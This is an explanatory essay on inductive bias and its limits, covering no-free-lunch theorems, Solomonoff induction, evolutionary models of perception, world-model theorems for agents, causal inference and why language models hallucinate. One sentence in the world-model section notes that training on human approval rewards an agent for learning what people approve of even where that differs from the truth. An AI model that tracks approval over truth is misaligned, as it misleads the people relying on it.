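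This fits a reply to Hume that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child. A doctor who relies on a drug trial assumes that her patients resemble the participants in the ways that affect how the drug works, but she doesn't have to assume that nature as a whole is uniform. Her assumption still needs support, which will rest on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that they have no way to end the regress. But people can examine such specific assumptions one at a time. This also makes Antony's bias paradox somewhat less troubling, because we can accept that every learner has biases and still object to a particular one.

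### Simplicity as the missing assumption

Some researchers think that nearly all learning can rest on one assumption, that the world is simpler than it might have been. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) argues for this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results.

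Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. At most one string in about 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Wolpert's average therefore gives almost all its weight to data with no pattern, whereas real datasets compress very well. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on various subjects, and they compressed most of these sets of labels far more than would be possible if the labels were random.

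They also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even in settings they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks still learned, and the researchers used how far the trained networks could be compressed to prove limits on their error. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas. Untrained language models with random settings also tended to give simpler sequences higher probability.

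The result for untrained models matters most here, because these systems had read no human text and had no evolutionary history, yet they already favoured some continuations over others. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a 2026 paper on AI in physics, argues that transformers, the network design behind most language models, succeed with text, images and sound because their biases suit the problems people care about, even though this success may make them look unbiased. Designers add further biases when they choose what to penalise in training, or which changes to an input leave its meaning the same. For example, an engineer might train a network on mirror images of every picture. This is sensible for pictures of cats, but it would teach a reading program that "b" and "d" are the same letter.

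How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a word for Goodman's "grue", the grue hypothesis is as short as the green one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore treats a preference for simple models as a substantive assumption that includes the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any set of preferences can count as a preference for simplicity, given a code that assigns short descriptions to the favoured cases.

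Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning from experience which kind of simplicity works. Learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, with each past problem as a single data point, so the same counting applies. However many problems the learner has solved, the remaining possibilities are evenly divided over what the next one will be like.

Evolution can't learn without assumptions either. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a toy model with an infinite population of creatures, each wired to give one of 19 answers to each of 19 questions. The creatures face a new question each day, and only those that answer correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors are right about those three questions. But if the original population contained every possible wiring in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will answer correctly on the fourth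 day, the same proportion as on the first. Real evolution has done much better. They suggest that this is because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones, so life began with a bias it hadn't learned.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The most ambitious attempt at a neutral starting point came from Ray Solomonoff in 1964. He imagined feeding a computer a program made of random coin flips and asking how likely its output is to start with a given string x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, gives the formula:

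M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))

The sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program therefore gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict, the learner discards every program that contradicts the data and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights. After 010101, a program that alternates forever and a program that prints 010101 followed by endless zeros both remain, but the first is probably shorter, so its prediction gets more weight.

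Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), see this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* even describes the old question of how to choose a prior as solved.

The method does guarantee a limit on how much worse it can predict than any computable predictor. The limit is in terms of log loss, which is one bit when a predictor gave a probability of one half to what happened, two bits for a quarter, and so on. Solomonoff's mixture M includes every computable predictor ν with some positive weight w, so the probability M(x) that it gives to a sequence x is at least w × ν(x). Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of ν. For a predictor with a weight of 2^(−100), the excess is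 at most 100 bits over the whole sequence, or an average of 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

But nobody can run it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prediction program that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by checking at each step which of two possible symbols the program rates less likely to come next, and writing that one down. The program never gives the next symbol more than a 50% chance, so it never learns the sequence. Yet the sequence has a definite pattern, because a second program that runs the first and reverses its predictions will get every symbol right. So no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce, and this applies to any AI that runs on a computer, however advanced.

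Sterkenburg also questions whether the mixture is universal even in theory. Its guarantee covers only patterns a computer could generate, and it's hard to know whether nature is limited to those.

The prior also depends on which computer is chosen as the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Defenders answer that the difference fades as data accumulate, since any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. This is true, but it may take a great deal of data, and for sequences of any given length, somebody can choose a reference machine that makes the prior favour whatever they like. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the priors converge only for the ideal method, which nobody can run, and that the approximations people can run lose the guarantee of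 convergence.

Ebtekar and colleagues published their defence in September 2026. One of them, Hutter, also wrote much of the earlier case for the theory. They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", which means everything the learner can already look up or use. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a program with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, so it is highly accessible to that program. Tomorrow's share prices aren't accessible to anybody. The learner then favours programs that are short given all this background. The choice of reference machine matters less, because a learner with access to a better one can use it.

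The paper's main theorem limits any rival's advantage over this learner to the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine. For example, a rival that predicts next year's football results perfectly must have the results, or something equivalent, written into it. The paper also proves that no small program can create such information from nothing.

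I think this is the best answer available, but it doesn't guarantee an unbiased view of the world. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure the learner will predict accurately. They can only show that no realistic alternative would do much better from the same starting point. That starting point isn't neutral either, because an engineer decides what information the system can access. If that information is mostly human writing, the AI would start from what humans have written. The ideal learner also has unlimited computing time, and Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that modern AI systems resemble it is preliminary. Sterkenburg remains unconvinced that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity or gives machine learning a useful ideal.

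### When a bias reduces error

The proofs so far concern inductive bias. A short piece of algebra shows when it also pays to accept some statistical bias. Suppose a learner predicts an outcome y, which equals a true value f plus some random disturbance e that averages zero. The learner's prediction p depends on which training data it happened to get, and p̄ is its average over all the training sets it might have had. The error in a single case is

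y − p = e + (f − p̄) + (p̄ − p)

Now square both sides and take the average. The products of different terms vanish, because e and (p̄ − p) each average zero and are independent of each other, while (f − p̄) is a fixed number. This leaves

average squared error = (f − p̄)² + average of (p̄ − p)² + average of e²

or error = bias² + variance + noise. "Noise" here means randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no learner can remove without better inputs. What Kahneman calls noise in the judgement of clinicians belongs to the variance.

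Suppose the temperature outside is 10 degrees, and a thermometer gives readings that average 10 with a variance of 9. The readings are unbiased, and their average squared error is 9. A weather app reports the midpoint between the thermometer's reading and 8 degrees, the usual temperature for the month. Its reports average 9 degrees, so the squared bias is 1. Halving the weight on the reading divides the variance by four, to 2.25. The app's average squared error is the sum of the two, 3.25, so it is much more accurate than the thermometer despite its bias.

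Then the owner moves to a warmer country and forgets to change the settings, so the app still uses 0 degrees as its guess. Its reports now average 5 degrees and its squared bias is 25, which brings the error to 27.25, about three times that of the plain reading. A rough guess can still help, since any guess between about 4.8 and 15.2 degrees would give a smaller error than the thermometer alone. But a single reading isn't enough to determine whether the guess is in that range.

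With more data, mixing in the guess can increase the error. The average of 100 independent readings has a variance of 0.09, and mixing it equally with the guess of 8 would raise the error to about 1.02. A well-designed learner therefore relies less on its initial guess as evidence builds up, as Bayes' rule also requires.

Even then, the learner makes assumptions. Anyone who trusts the average of 100 thermometer readings assumes that the errors cancel out. If the thermometer always read two degrees too high, its readings would agree with one another just as well. The owner could check it against a better thermometer, but would then have to trust that one.

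## Models of whether rewards favour true perception

Every learner has to start with some assumptions. Animals got theirs from natural selection, which favours accurate perception only when it helps them survive and reproduce. Training a machine works in much the same way, because it keeps the settings that score well on the training target. If rewards of this kind tend to favour false perceptions, a machine could end up with them too. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when rewards favour accuracy.

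### Hoffman's interface theory

Vision scientists usually assume that human perception evolved to be mostly accurate, because animals that saw their surroundings correctly left more descendants. Hoffman disagrees in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, where he compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be green, rectangular and in the middle of the screen, but the file has no colour or shape. The icon is useful because it hides the voltages and circuits that the user would otherwise have to deal with. Hoffman thinks space, time and physical objects are icons of this kind, which evolved in our species to guide useful action.

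A commentary in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* series objects that people's inability to detect X-rays doesn't make perception false, and that instruments can partly overcome this limitation. Hoffman's claim goes well beyond such limits, because it also covers what people do perceive. He thinks that even a perfect description in terms of objects and places would use the wrong vocabulary.

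Hoffman treats perception as a map P: W → X from states of the world (W) to experiences (X). A veridical map preserves the world's structure, so a saltier pool also tastes saltier. An interface map only has to link experiences to states of the world in some systematic way, and Hoffman calls it strict if it doesn't preserve all of the world's structure. A map that lost only a little of the structure would still be strict, so it is much easier to show that perception is a strict interface than to show that it hides reality altogether.

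Hoffman answers two obvious objections. Asked why he doesn't pick up a rattlesnake if it is only an icon, he replies that he wouldn't carelessly drag a file's icon to the trash either, because what people do with an icon can have serious consequences even if the icon isn't a literal picture of reality. Asked how engineers could land a spacecraft on Mars without knowing what space is really like, he cites a theorem he proved with colleagues. According to the theorem, creatures could perceive three-dimensional space and perfectly predict the results of their actions in it whatever structure reality had, as long as reality had enough different states.

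Another objection is that the theory of evolution assumes that organisms and DNA exist. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract process of variation, selection and retention. This reply is incomplete because the evidence that selection shaped human senses consists of fossils, genes and living animals, which are all icons according to his theory. He also claims support from quantum experiments, which he takes to show that objects have no definite properties when nobody observes them. But those experiments rule out definite properties only if other assumptions hold, such as that no influence travels faster than light, and in some interpretations of quantum mechanics particles have definite positions even when unobserved.

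### What "fitness beats truth" proves

Hoffman's main argument comes from evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when the more successful ones leave more offspring. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, describe a game in which two animals take turns to choose among territories that hold different amounts of some resource. A fitness function f gives the payoff of each amount. Both animals have the same percepts, the same prior and the same knowledge of f, and they differ only in how they choose:

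- The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world for each percept, looks up the payoff of that state, and picks the percept with the best result.
- The "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each percept x, which is the sum of f(w) × P(w | x) over all the states w that could have produced it, and picks the highest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of red berries are ripe, 30% are unripe and 30% are rotten. A ripe red berry is worth 10 and the others nothing, while every blue berry is worth 6. A Truth animal assumes any red berry is ripe, because that is the most likely state, so it picks red and earns 4 on average. A Fitness-only animal compares the average values, 4 for red and 6 for blue, so it picks blue and earns 6.

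In any single choice, Fitness-only can't do worse on average, because it picks whatever has the highest expected payoff. The theorem concerns how often it does strictly better. Hoffman gives the probability, for fitness functions in general, as at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of different percepts. That is a third for an animal with four percepts, 80% for one with eleven and 98% for one with 101. So he concludes that more complex perception makes truth less likely to survive.

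A standard equation for population change turns these payoffs into a prediction about evolution. If a share xᵢ of the population uses strategy i, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − φ)

where fᵢ is the strategy's average payoff and φ is the average for the whole population. Suppose a tenth of the animals earn 6 and the rest earn 4. The population average is 4.2, so the better strategy's share grows at 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 per unit of time, and it eventually takes over.

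The theorem is less surprising than its name suggests. Fitness-only uses the probability of every possible state of the world, so it needs beliefs at least as accurate as those of the Truth strategy, which starts with the same probabilities and then discards all but the highest. Fitness-only is ordinary statistical decision-making under uncertainty. Truth loses because it acts as if the most probable state were certain, and an animal can avoid that mistake while having a very accurate picture of the world. Both strategies also use the same set of percepts, so the game doesn't compare two ways of seeing. These definitions therefore don't support Hoffman's description of the theorem as a contest between an interface and a perception of the whole of reality.

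Prakash and colleagues argue against a model used by many vision scientists, which treats seeing as a search for the most probable scene. Choosing the most probable scene does give the best chance of naming the true state. The abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), makes the theorem conditional on the assumption that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. The theorem succeeds as an argument against treating the most probable scene as the goal of vision.

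### When a payoff code beats an accurate one

Hoffman and his collaborators have also simulated contests between ways of perceiving. In these simulations, interfaces drove veridical perceptions with the same number of percepts to extinction. A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how that can happen.

An animal is looking for a water hole. Water levels from 1 to 5 are equally likely, and their payoffs are 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0, because too little water leaves the animal thirsty and too much may drown it. The animal has only two percepts, say light and dark, and it chooses whichever of two sites looks better.

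One code preserves order by showing levels 1–3 as light and 4–5 as dark. Light sites are worth 5 on average and dark ones 2.5, so the animal prefers light. Both sites are dark 16% of the time, so it earns 0.84 × 5 + 0.16 × 2.5 = 4.6. Another code groups levels by payoff, showing 2–4 as light and 1 and 5 as dark. Light sites are then worth 6.67 on average and dark ones nothing, so the animal earns 0.84 × 6.67 = 5.6. None of the fifteen ways to sort five levels into two groups earns more, but an animal with this code can't tell a nearly dry hole from a dangerously deep one.

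The payoff code wins because the payoff rises and then falls as the water gets deeper. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) argue that such payoffs are common, since too little or too much of many things, including oxygen, can kill. They also counted all possible payoff functions and found that the proportion preserving a structure such as order shrinks towards zero as the numbers of states and payoff values grow. Small cases are easy to check. With five water levels and five possible payoffs, there are 3,125 payoff functions, and in 126 of them (4%) the payoff never falls as the water rises. With ten of each, the proportion is less than one in 100,000.

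This count gives every payoff function equal weight, just as Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every learning problem, and it is open to the same objection. Most of these functions vary randomly, so a pool might be nourishing at one depth, deadly an inch deeper and nourishing again an inch below that. Real payoffs usually change gradually. Even when they rise and then fall, an animal gains from knowing which depths are close to each other. Prakash and colleagues accept that their conclusion would fail under restrictive assumptions about payoffs, but they want a non-circular justification for those assumptions. Wolpert similarly put the burden of proof on his critics.

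### Perception that serves several goals

Animals use water for more than one purpose. Suppose the same animal also needs to bathe, and deeper water is always better for this, with payoffs of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. With the order-preserving code, the animal can prefer dark sites, which are worth 8.75 on average against 2.5 for light ones, and it earns 0.64 × 8.75 + 0.36 × 2.5 = 6.5. The payoff code doesn't help the animal choose a bathing site, because its light and dark sites are both worth 5 on average.

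| Code | Drinking | Bathing | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving (1–3 against 4–5) | 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.55 |
| Payoff (2–4 against 1 and 5) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

If the two goals are equally frequent, the order-preserving code wins, and none of the other fourteen codes beats it. It still beats the payoff code as long as bathing makes up more than 40% of the animal's choices.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) make a general version of this argument in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Their example is a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water but whose best food lives in fresh water. A frog that perceived only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs" would confuse fresh pools with very salty ones and go hungry. People have far more goals than the frog and may want the same stick as kindling or as a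 weapon.

An animal could avoid the problem if its perception changed with each goal, but Berke and colleagues argue that perception is mostly too inflexible for that. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, and it still looks longer after people have measured both. A stick also looks the same whether someone wants a fire or a weapon. One set of percepts therefore has to serve many purposes.

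They tested the idea with simulated evolution. Each simulated animal began with a random map from resources to percepts and then foraged. The most successful foragers were more likely to reproduce, and there was no separate reward for accurate perception. Offspring combined their parents' maps, with occasional mutations. As the number of independent goals increased, the difference between interface and veridical perception disappeared.

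Hoffman's side might answer that evolution could tune perception to the average payoff over all goals. Berke and colleagues reply that an animal never receives this average payoff. When a predator is coming, it matters whether an apple is good to throw, not how useful it is on average over a lifetime.

Other critics have found different conditions that favour accurate perception. In 2019 the philosopher Manolo Martínez offered counterexamples in which information is useful only in combination. Suppose red berries are safe in the wet season and poisonous in the dry one, green berries are the reverse, and all four combinations are equally common. Colour alone then doesn't indicate whether a berry is safe, so vision can't usefully label berries "good" or "bad". The animal has to see the colour and combine it with what it knows about the season. An animal with several senses can therefore need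 accurate information about the world before it can work out what is good for it.

In *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, Worden (2024) argues that fitness beats truth only for animals with very few choices of action. Bees and bats must control their movements at every waking moment, and a mistake about where things are can kill them, so he thinks selection has favoured accurate models of nearby space for more than 500 million years. His program shows how a bee could locate a stationary object by combining several lines of sight as it flies. But the claim that real animals come close to the best possible model rests partly on informal observations, such as how neatly insects land.

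### When less information pays

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) checked whether an animal can do better by knowing less, as the water example might suggest, using a world small enough to list every case. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one task is to name the first digit. An agent that sorts the states by their first digit retains one bit of information and is always right. An agent that recognises 01 and 11 individually but confuses 00 with 10 retains more information, 1.5 bits on average, but less of it concerns the first digit, so the agent can be right at most 75% of the time.

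There are fifteen ways to group the four states. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every pair of groupings on three tasks and four mixtures of tasks, a total of 735 comparisons. The less informative grouping allowed a better score in 60 of them and the more informative one in 296. In the rest, the two groupings tied in score or in the amount of information.

Losing information was never an advantage in itself. If one grouping keeps every distinction that another makes and adds more, its best possible score can't be lower, because the agent can ignore the extra distinctions. In 135 comparisons of this kind, the finer grouping did better 90 times and equally well 45 times. With five percepts instead of two, the animal at the water hole could earn 6.0 from drinking and 7.0 from bathing, which is better than either two-percept code on either goal.

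Information can still take more resources to retain than it is worth. In one comparison, an agent that could recognise a single state scored 75%, and one that recognised nothing scored 50%. The first agent retained about 0.81 bits, so its advantage disappears if more than about 31 percentage points are deducted for each bit. A machine with plenty of memory may therefore have less reason to discard distinctions than an animal with a small brain. But the comparison assumes that each agent has already found the best way to use what it knows, and learning to do so can be hard.

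The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it uses established mathematics. Its scores measure success at a task, so they can't show which agents would spread through a population. A count of bits also doesn't show whether a representation preserves the structure of the world.

### How Hoffman's side can reply

Hoffman and Singh (2012) considered animals with several goals and saw "no principled reason why" more goals would lead to veridical perception, as quoted by Berke and colleagues. They left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues have since built such models, in which having more goals did favour veridical perception.

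Hoffman's side has a more radical reply in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, where Prakash and colleagues point out that people read every instrument with human senses and describe the results in human concepts. They argue that when a thermometer agrees with someone's feeling of warmth, the agreement may only be between two kinds of human observation, neither of which need resemble reality. On this view, Berke's simulated frogs could learn the order of the salt levels, but salt levels would also be part of the interface.

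No experiment with thermometers or simulated frogs could refute this reply. But the reply also makes the theory less relevant to comparisons between people and machines, because cameras and computers would belong to the interface too. Someone who asks whether an AI system judges distances better than a person wants to know which of them agrees better with a tape measure, and we can find that out whether or not space is ultimately real.

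### Agents with many goals need a world model

Berke's argument about goals has a counterpart for machines. In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue goals. Engineers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model or can rely on well-chosen reactions. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that does well at enough long-range goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training.

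Their goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the door, then push it, then have it open", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

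√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot works near a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An engineer lets the robot choose between pressing a left-hand button and then having the door open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or pressing a right-hand button and then having it open more than 50 times. A competent robot presses the right-hand button, because the second goal is much easier to achieve. If the engineer changes 50 to 90, the robot presses the left-hand button. The number at which it switches will be close to 70, so the engineer can estimate how often the door opens from the robot's choices alone.

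Under the formula, if an outcome has a 50% chance and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the model's error is at most 0.1 when n is 101 and at most 0.01 when n is 10,001. So an agent that fails often must still have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's requirements, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

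An agent that cares only about its next step can succeed without a world model, though it might still have one. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities of different outcomes, even if it always chooses perfectly. Suppose an agent wants only to win on its next pull of a lever. It should pull the first lever whether the two pay out 60% and 30% of the time or 90% and 10%, so its choice shows which lever is better but not how good either is. Suppose instead that it must choose between trying for three wins in a row on the first lever and a single win on the second. At 60% and 30%, its chances are about 22% and 30%, so it should pick the second lever. At 90% and 10%, they are about 73% and 10%, so it should pick the first. Only an agent that has learned something about the actual probabilities can choose well in both cases.

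The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules, and is fully visible to the agent, and that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise. For agents that randomise, the result holds only if they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and their choices give a less precise estimate. Cifuentes also shows that agents need to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

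*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out which environment they are in. For example, a robot might work in two warehouses with identical corridors. At one corner, its camera shows the same view in both warehouses, but it must turn left in the one with an icy floor and right in the other. To do well in both, the robot must remember something that tells them apart. If the warehouses never required different actions, it could treat them as one. Telling environments apart doesn't guarantee that the robot's memory contains a full model of how each one responds to its actions. However, Yamin and colleagues prove that the memory does contain an approximate model if it holds enough information to estimate how well the robot would do at a range of goals that test predictions one step ahead.

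### What the world model can leave out

Rare events, such as a fire in the warehouse where a robot works, are among the things an agent could ignore. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, n is 101 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the permitted error is about 0.6%. That is six times the outcome's probability, so the agent could act as if the outcome never happened.

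The model can also omit anything that makes no difference to the agent's goals. People choose those goals when they train a machine, much as a habitat determines an animal's payoffs. Training an agent on human approval, for example, rewards it for learning what people approve of, even where that differs from the truth. The theorems apply to agents that choose actions, so they don't establish what a system trained only to predict the next word has learned, although researchers have looked for world models inside such systems.

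The theorems don't refute Hoffman either. They assume a given set of states, and a model is accurate in their sense if it correctly describes how those states follow one another. A perfect model of how desktop icons behave would therefore be accurate, even though the icons don't resemble the computer's inner workings.

The same limitation matters in practice for a machine, because its sensors partly determine what it can count as a state. For example, a hospital agent might know about patients' blood oxygen only through pulse oximeters, and all its goals might concern the readings. It could learn to predict every reading correctly and achieve every goal without learning that the readings are too high for patients with dark skin.

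## Formal limits set by the data and the training target

The hospital agent could not discover its mistake with a faster computer or more readings from the same oximeters. Researchers have proved similar limits on what a system can learn from data about causes and rare facts. The training target adds another limit because it affects how much of what a system has learned appears in its answers.

### Different worlds, same data

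Suppose a camera watches two warning lights, X and Y. In one possible world, X comes on at random half the time and Y copies it 90% of the time. In another, Y comes on at random and X copies it, with the same probabilities.

| | Y copies X | X copies Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | 45% | 45% |
| Both lights off | 45% | 45% |
| Only X on | 5% | 5% |
| Only Y on | 5% | 5% |
| Y on after a technician forces X on | 90% | 50% |

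A program that learns from the video can predict either light from the other with 90% accuracy, whichever world it is in. But it can't predict what will happen to Y if a technician switches X on by hand. A longer video would only make the estimates in the first four rows more precise.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining:

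- Seeing: P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where x happened.
- Doing: P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x happen.
- Imagining: P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead.

In their invented example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive a disease, against 32% of those who don't. But if everybody took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. This is because a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease. Nearly all the resistant people have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure, so most of those who take it are resistant. The drug raises survival from 70% to 100% in resistant people, but lowers it from 30% to zero in everyone else. A program trained on the hospital's records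 would correctly predict that patients on the drug tend to live, but if a health official gave the drug to everybody because of that prediction, more people would die.

An experiment can show how a treatment affects a group but leave open what would have happened to a particular patient without it. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial's results are the same in both cases. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that nobody can rerun the experiment on the same treated patients to see how they would have fared without the treatment.

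### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. They describe a world by a structural causal model, which consists of observable variables, unobserved background factors with their probabilities, and a function for each observable variable that sets its value from the others and the background. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every such model, complete data at one level don't determine the answers at the levels above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

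Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every causal model, another one produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions. Because this limit on the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, it isn't open to the complaint that critics made about Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, that nature doesn't draw its problems at random. The complaint could apply to the step from doing to imagining, where there are exceptions. If Y always copies X without error, for instance, experiments also settle what would have happened had X been different. Where the lower level doesn't determine the higher one, no amount of computing time, memory or lower-level data can supply the missing information.

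The theorem still allows machines to learn about causes. A technician who switches X on a hundred times can tell which world she is in, because Y will come on about 90 times in one and about 50 in the other. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places most ordinary machine learning, which finds patterns in a fixed set of data, at the level of seeing, and bandit algorithms, which try options and learn from the payoffs, at the level of doing. So a simple robot with access to the switch can learn something that a much larger system watching the video can't. Language models learn mostly from text, but a good deal of it describes experiments, so they can pick up causal knowledge second-hand.

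Added assumptions can also take the place of an experiment. Suppose an analyst of the drug records knows that, apart from chance, doctors went only by blood pressure when they prescribed the drug. She can then compare patients with similar blood pressure:

| | Share of population | Survive with drug | Survive without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

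Weighting each row by its share of the population gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it, the same rates an experiment would have found. But if the doctors also considered something they didn't write down, such as how ill a patient looked, the same calculation could give a wrong answer, and no one could detect the mistake from the records.

Several other sets of assumptions also work. For example, observations alone reveal the whole causal model if no hidden factor affects two variables at once, every effect is proportional to its cause, and the random disturbances don't follow a bell curve. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) mentions this case. It also proves that no amount of data could verify an assumption strong enough to let experimental results answer, in general, questions about what would have happened if things had been different.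 This is true even when the order of events is known. Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how a machine is wired.

### Facts that appear only once

A language model can also give false answers because the relevant fact was too rare in its training data. The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told to reply only if it knew. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

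Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some hallucinations would occur even if the training text contained no errors. Their argument starts with an estimate from Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species she has seen only once, then about 20% of the birds she sees next will belong to species that are new to her. Likewise, the share of training statements that appear exactly once indicates what share of future statements will contain facts that weren't in the training text.

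A model is calibrated, as the term is used here, if it produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. The share of its output made up of statements not in its training data must therefore be about the same as in real text. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch, nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that share will be false. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all online posts about who ate what, where and why appear only once. If so, a calibrated model would be wrong in about half of the posts it generated on the subject.

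Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose a model has seen 100 million examples of questions about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people who come up only once. Each question has 364 wrong answers. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so at least 18% of its answers will be wrong. A companion result shows that some calibrated method would be wrong at most about 20% of the time, so the limit is close to what is achievable.

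The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that people later ask about the same mix of subjects as in training. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the original bound sets no meaningful limit when the training set is large compared with the number of possible statements it leaves out.

Many hallucinations fall outside the theorem. Most published articles are mentioned in several places, so invented references aren't statistically inevitable. Arithmetic errors aren't either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Some mistakes go away with more computation. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

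Results from newer models partly support this. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, a Russian-language summary of a Nature report, describes how researchers retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models, the oldest from mid-2024. The newer models had almost stopped inventing academic references. The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. A medical AI researcher quoted in the summary also warns that invented references in scientific papers have become more common since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

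### Abstaining and looking things up

The limit applies to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, predicting text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates from a database of answered questions and a calculator, if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't rule out such a system because the system isn't calibrated. It produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text.

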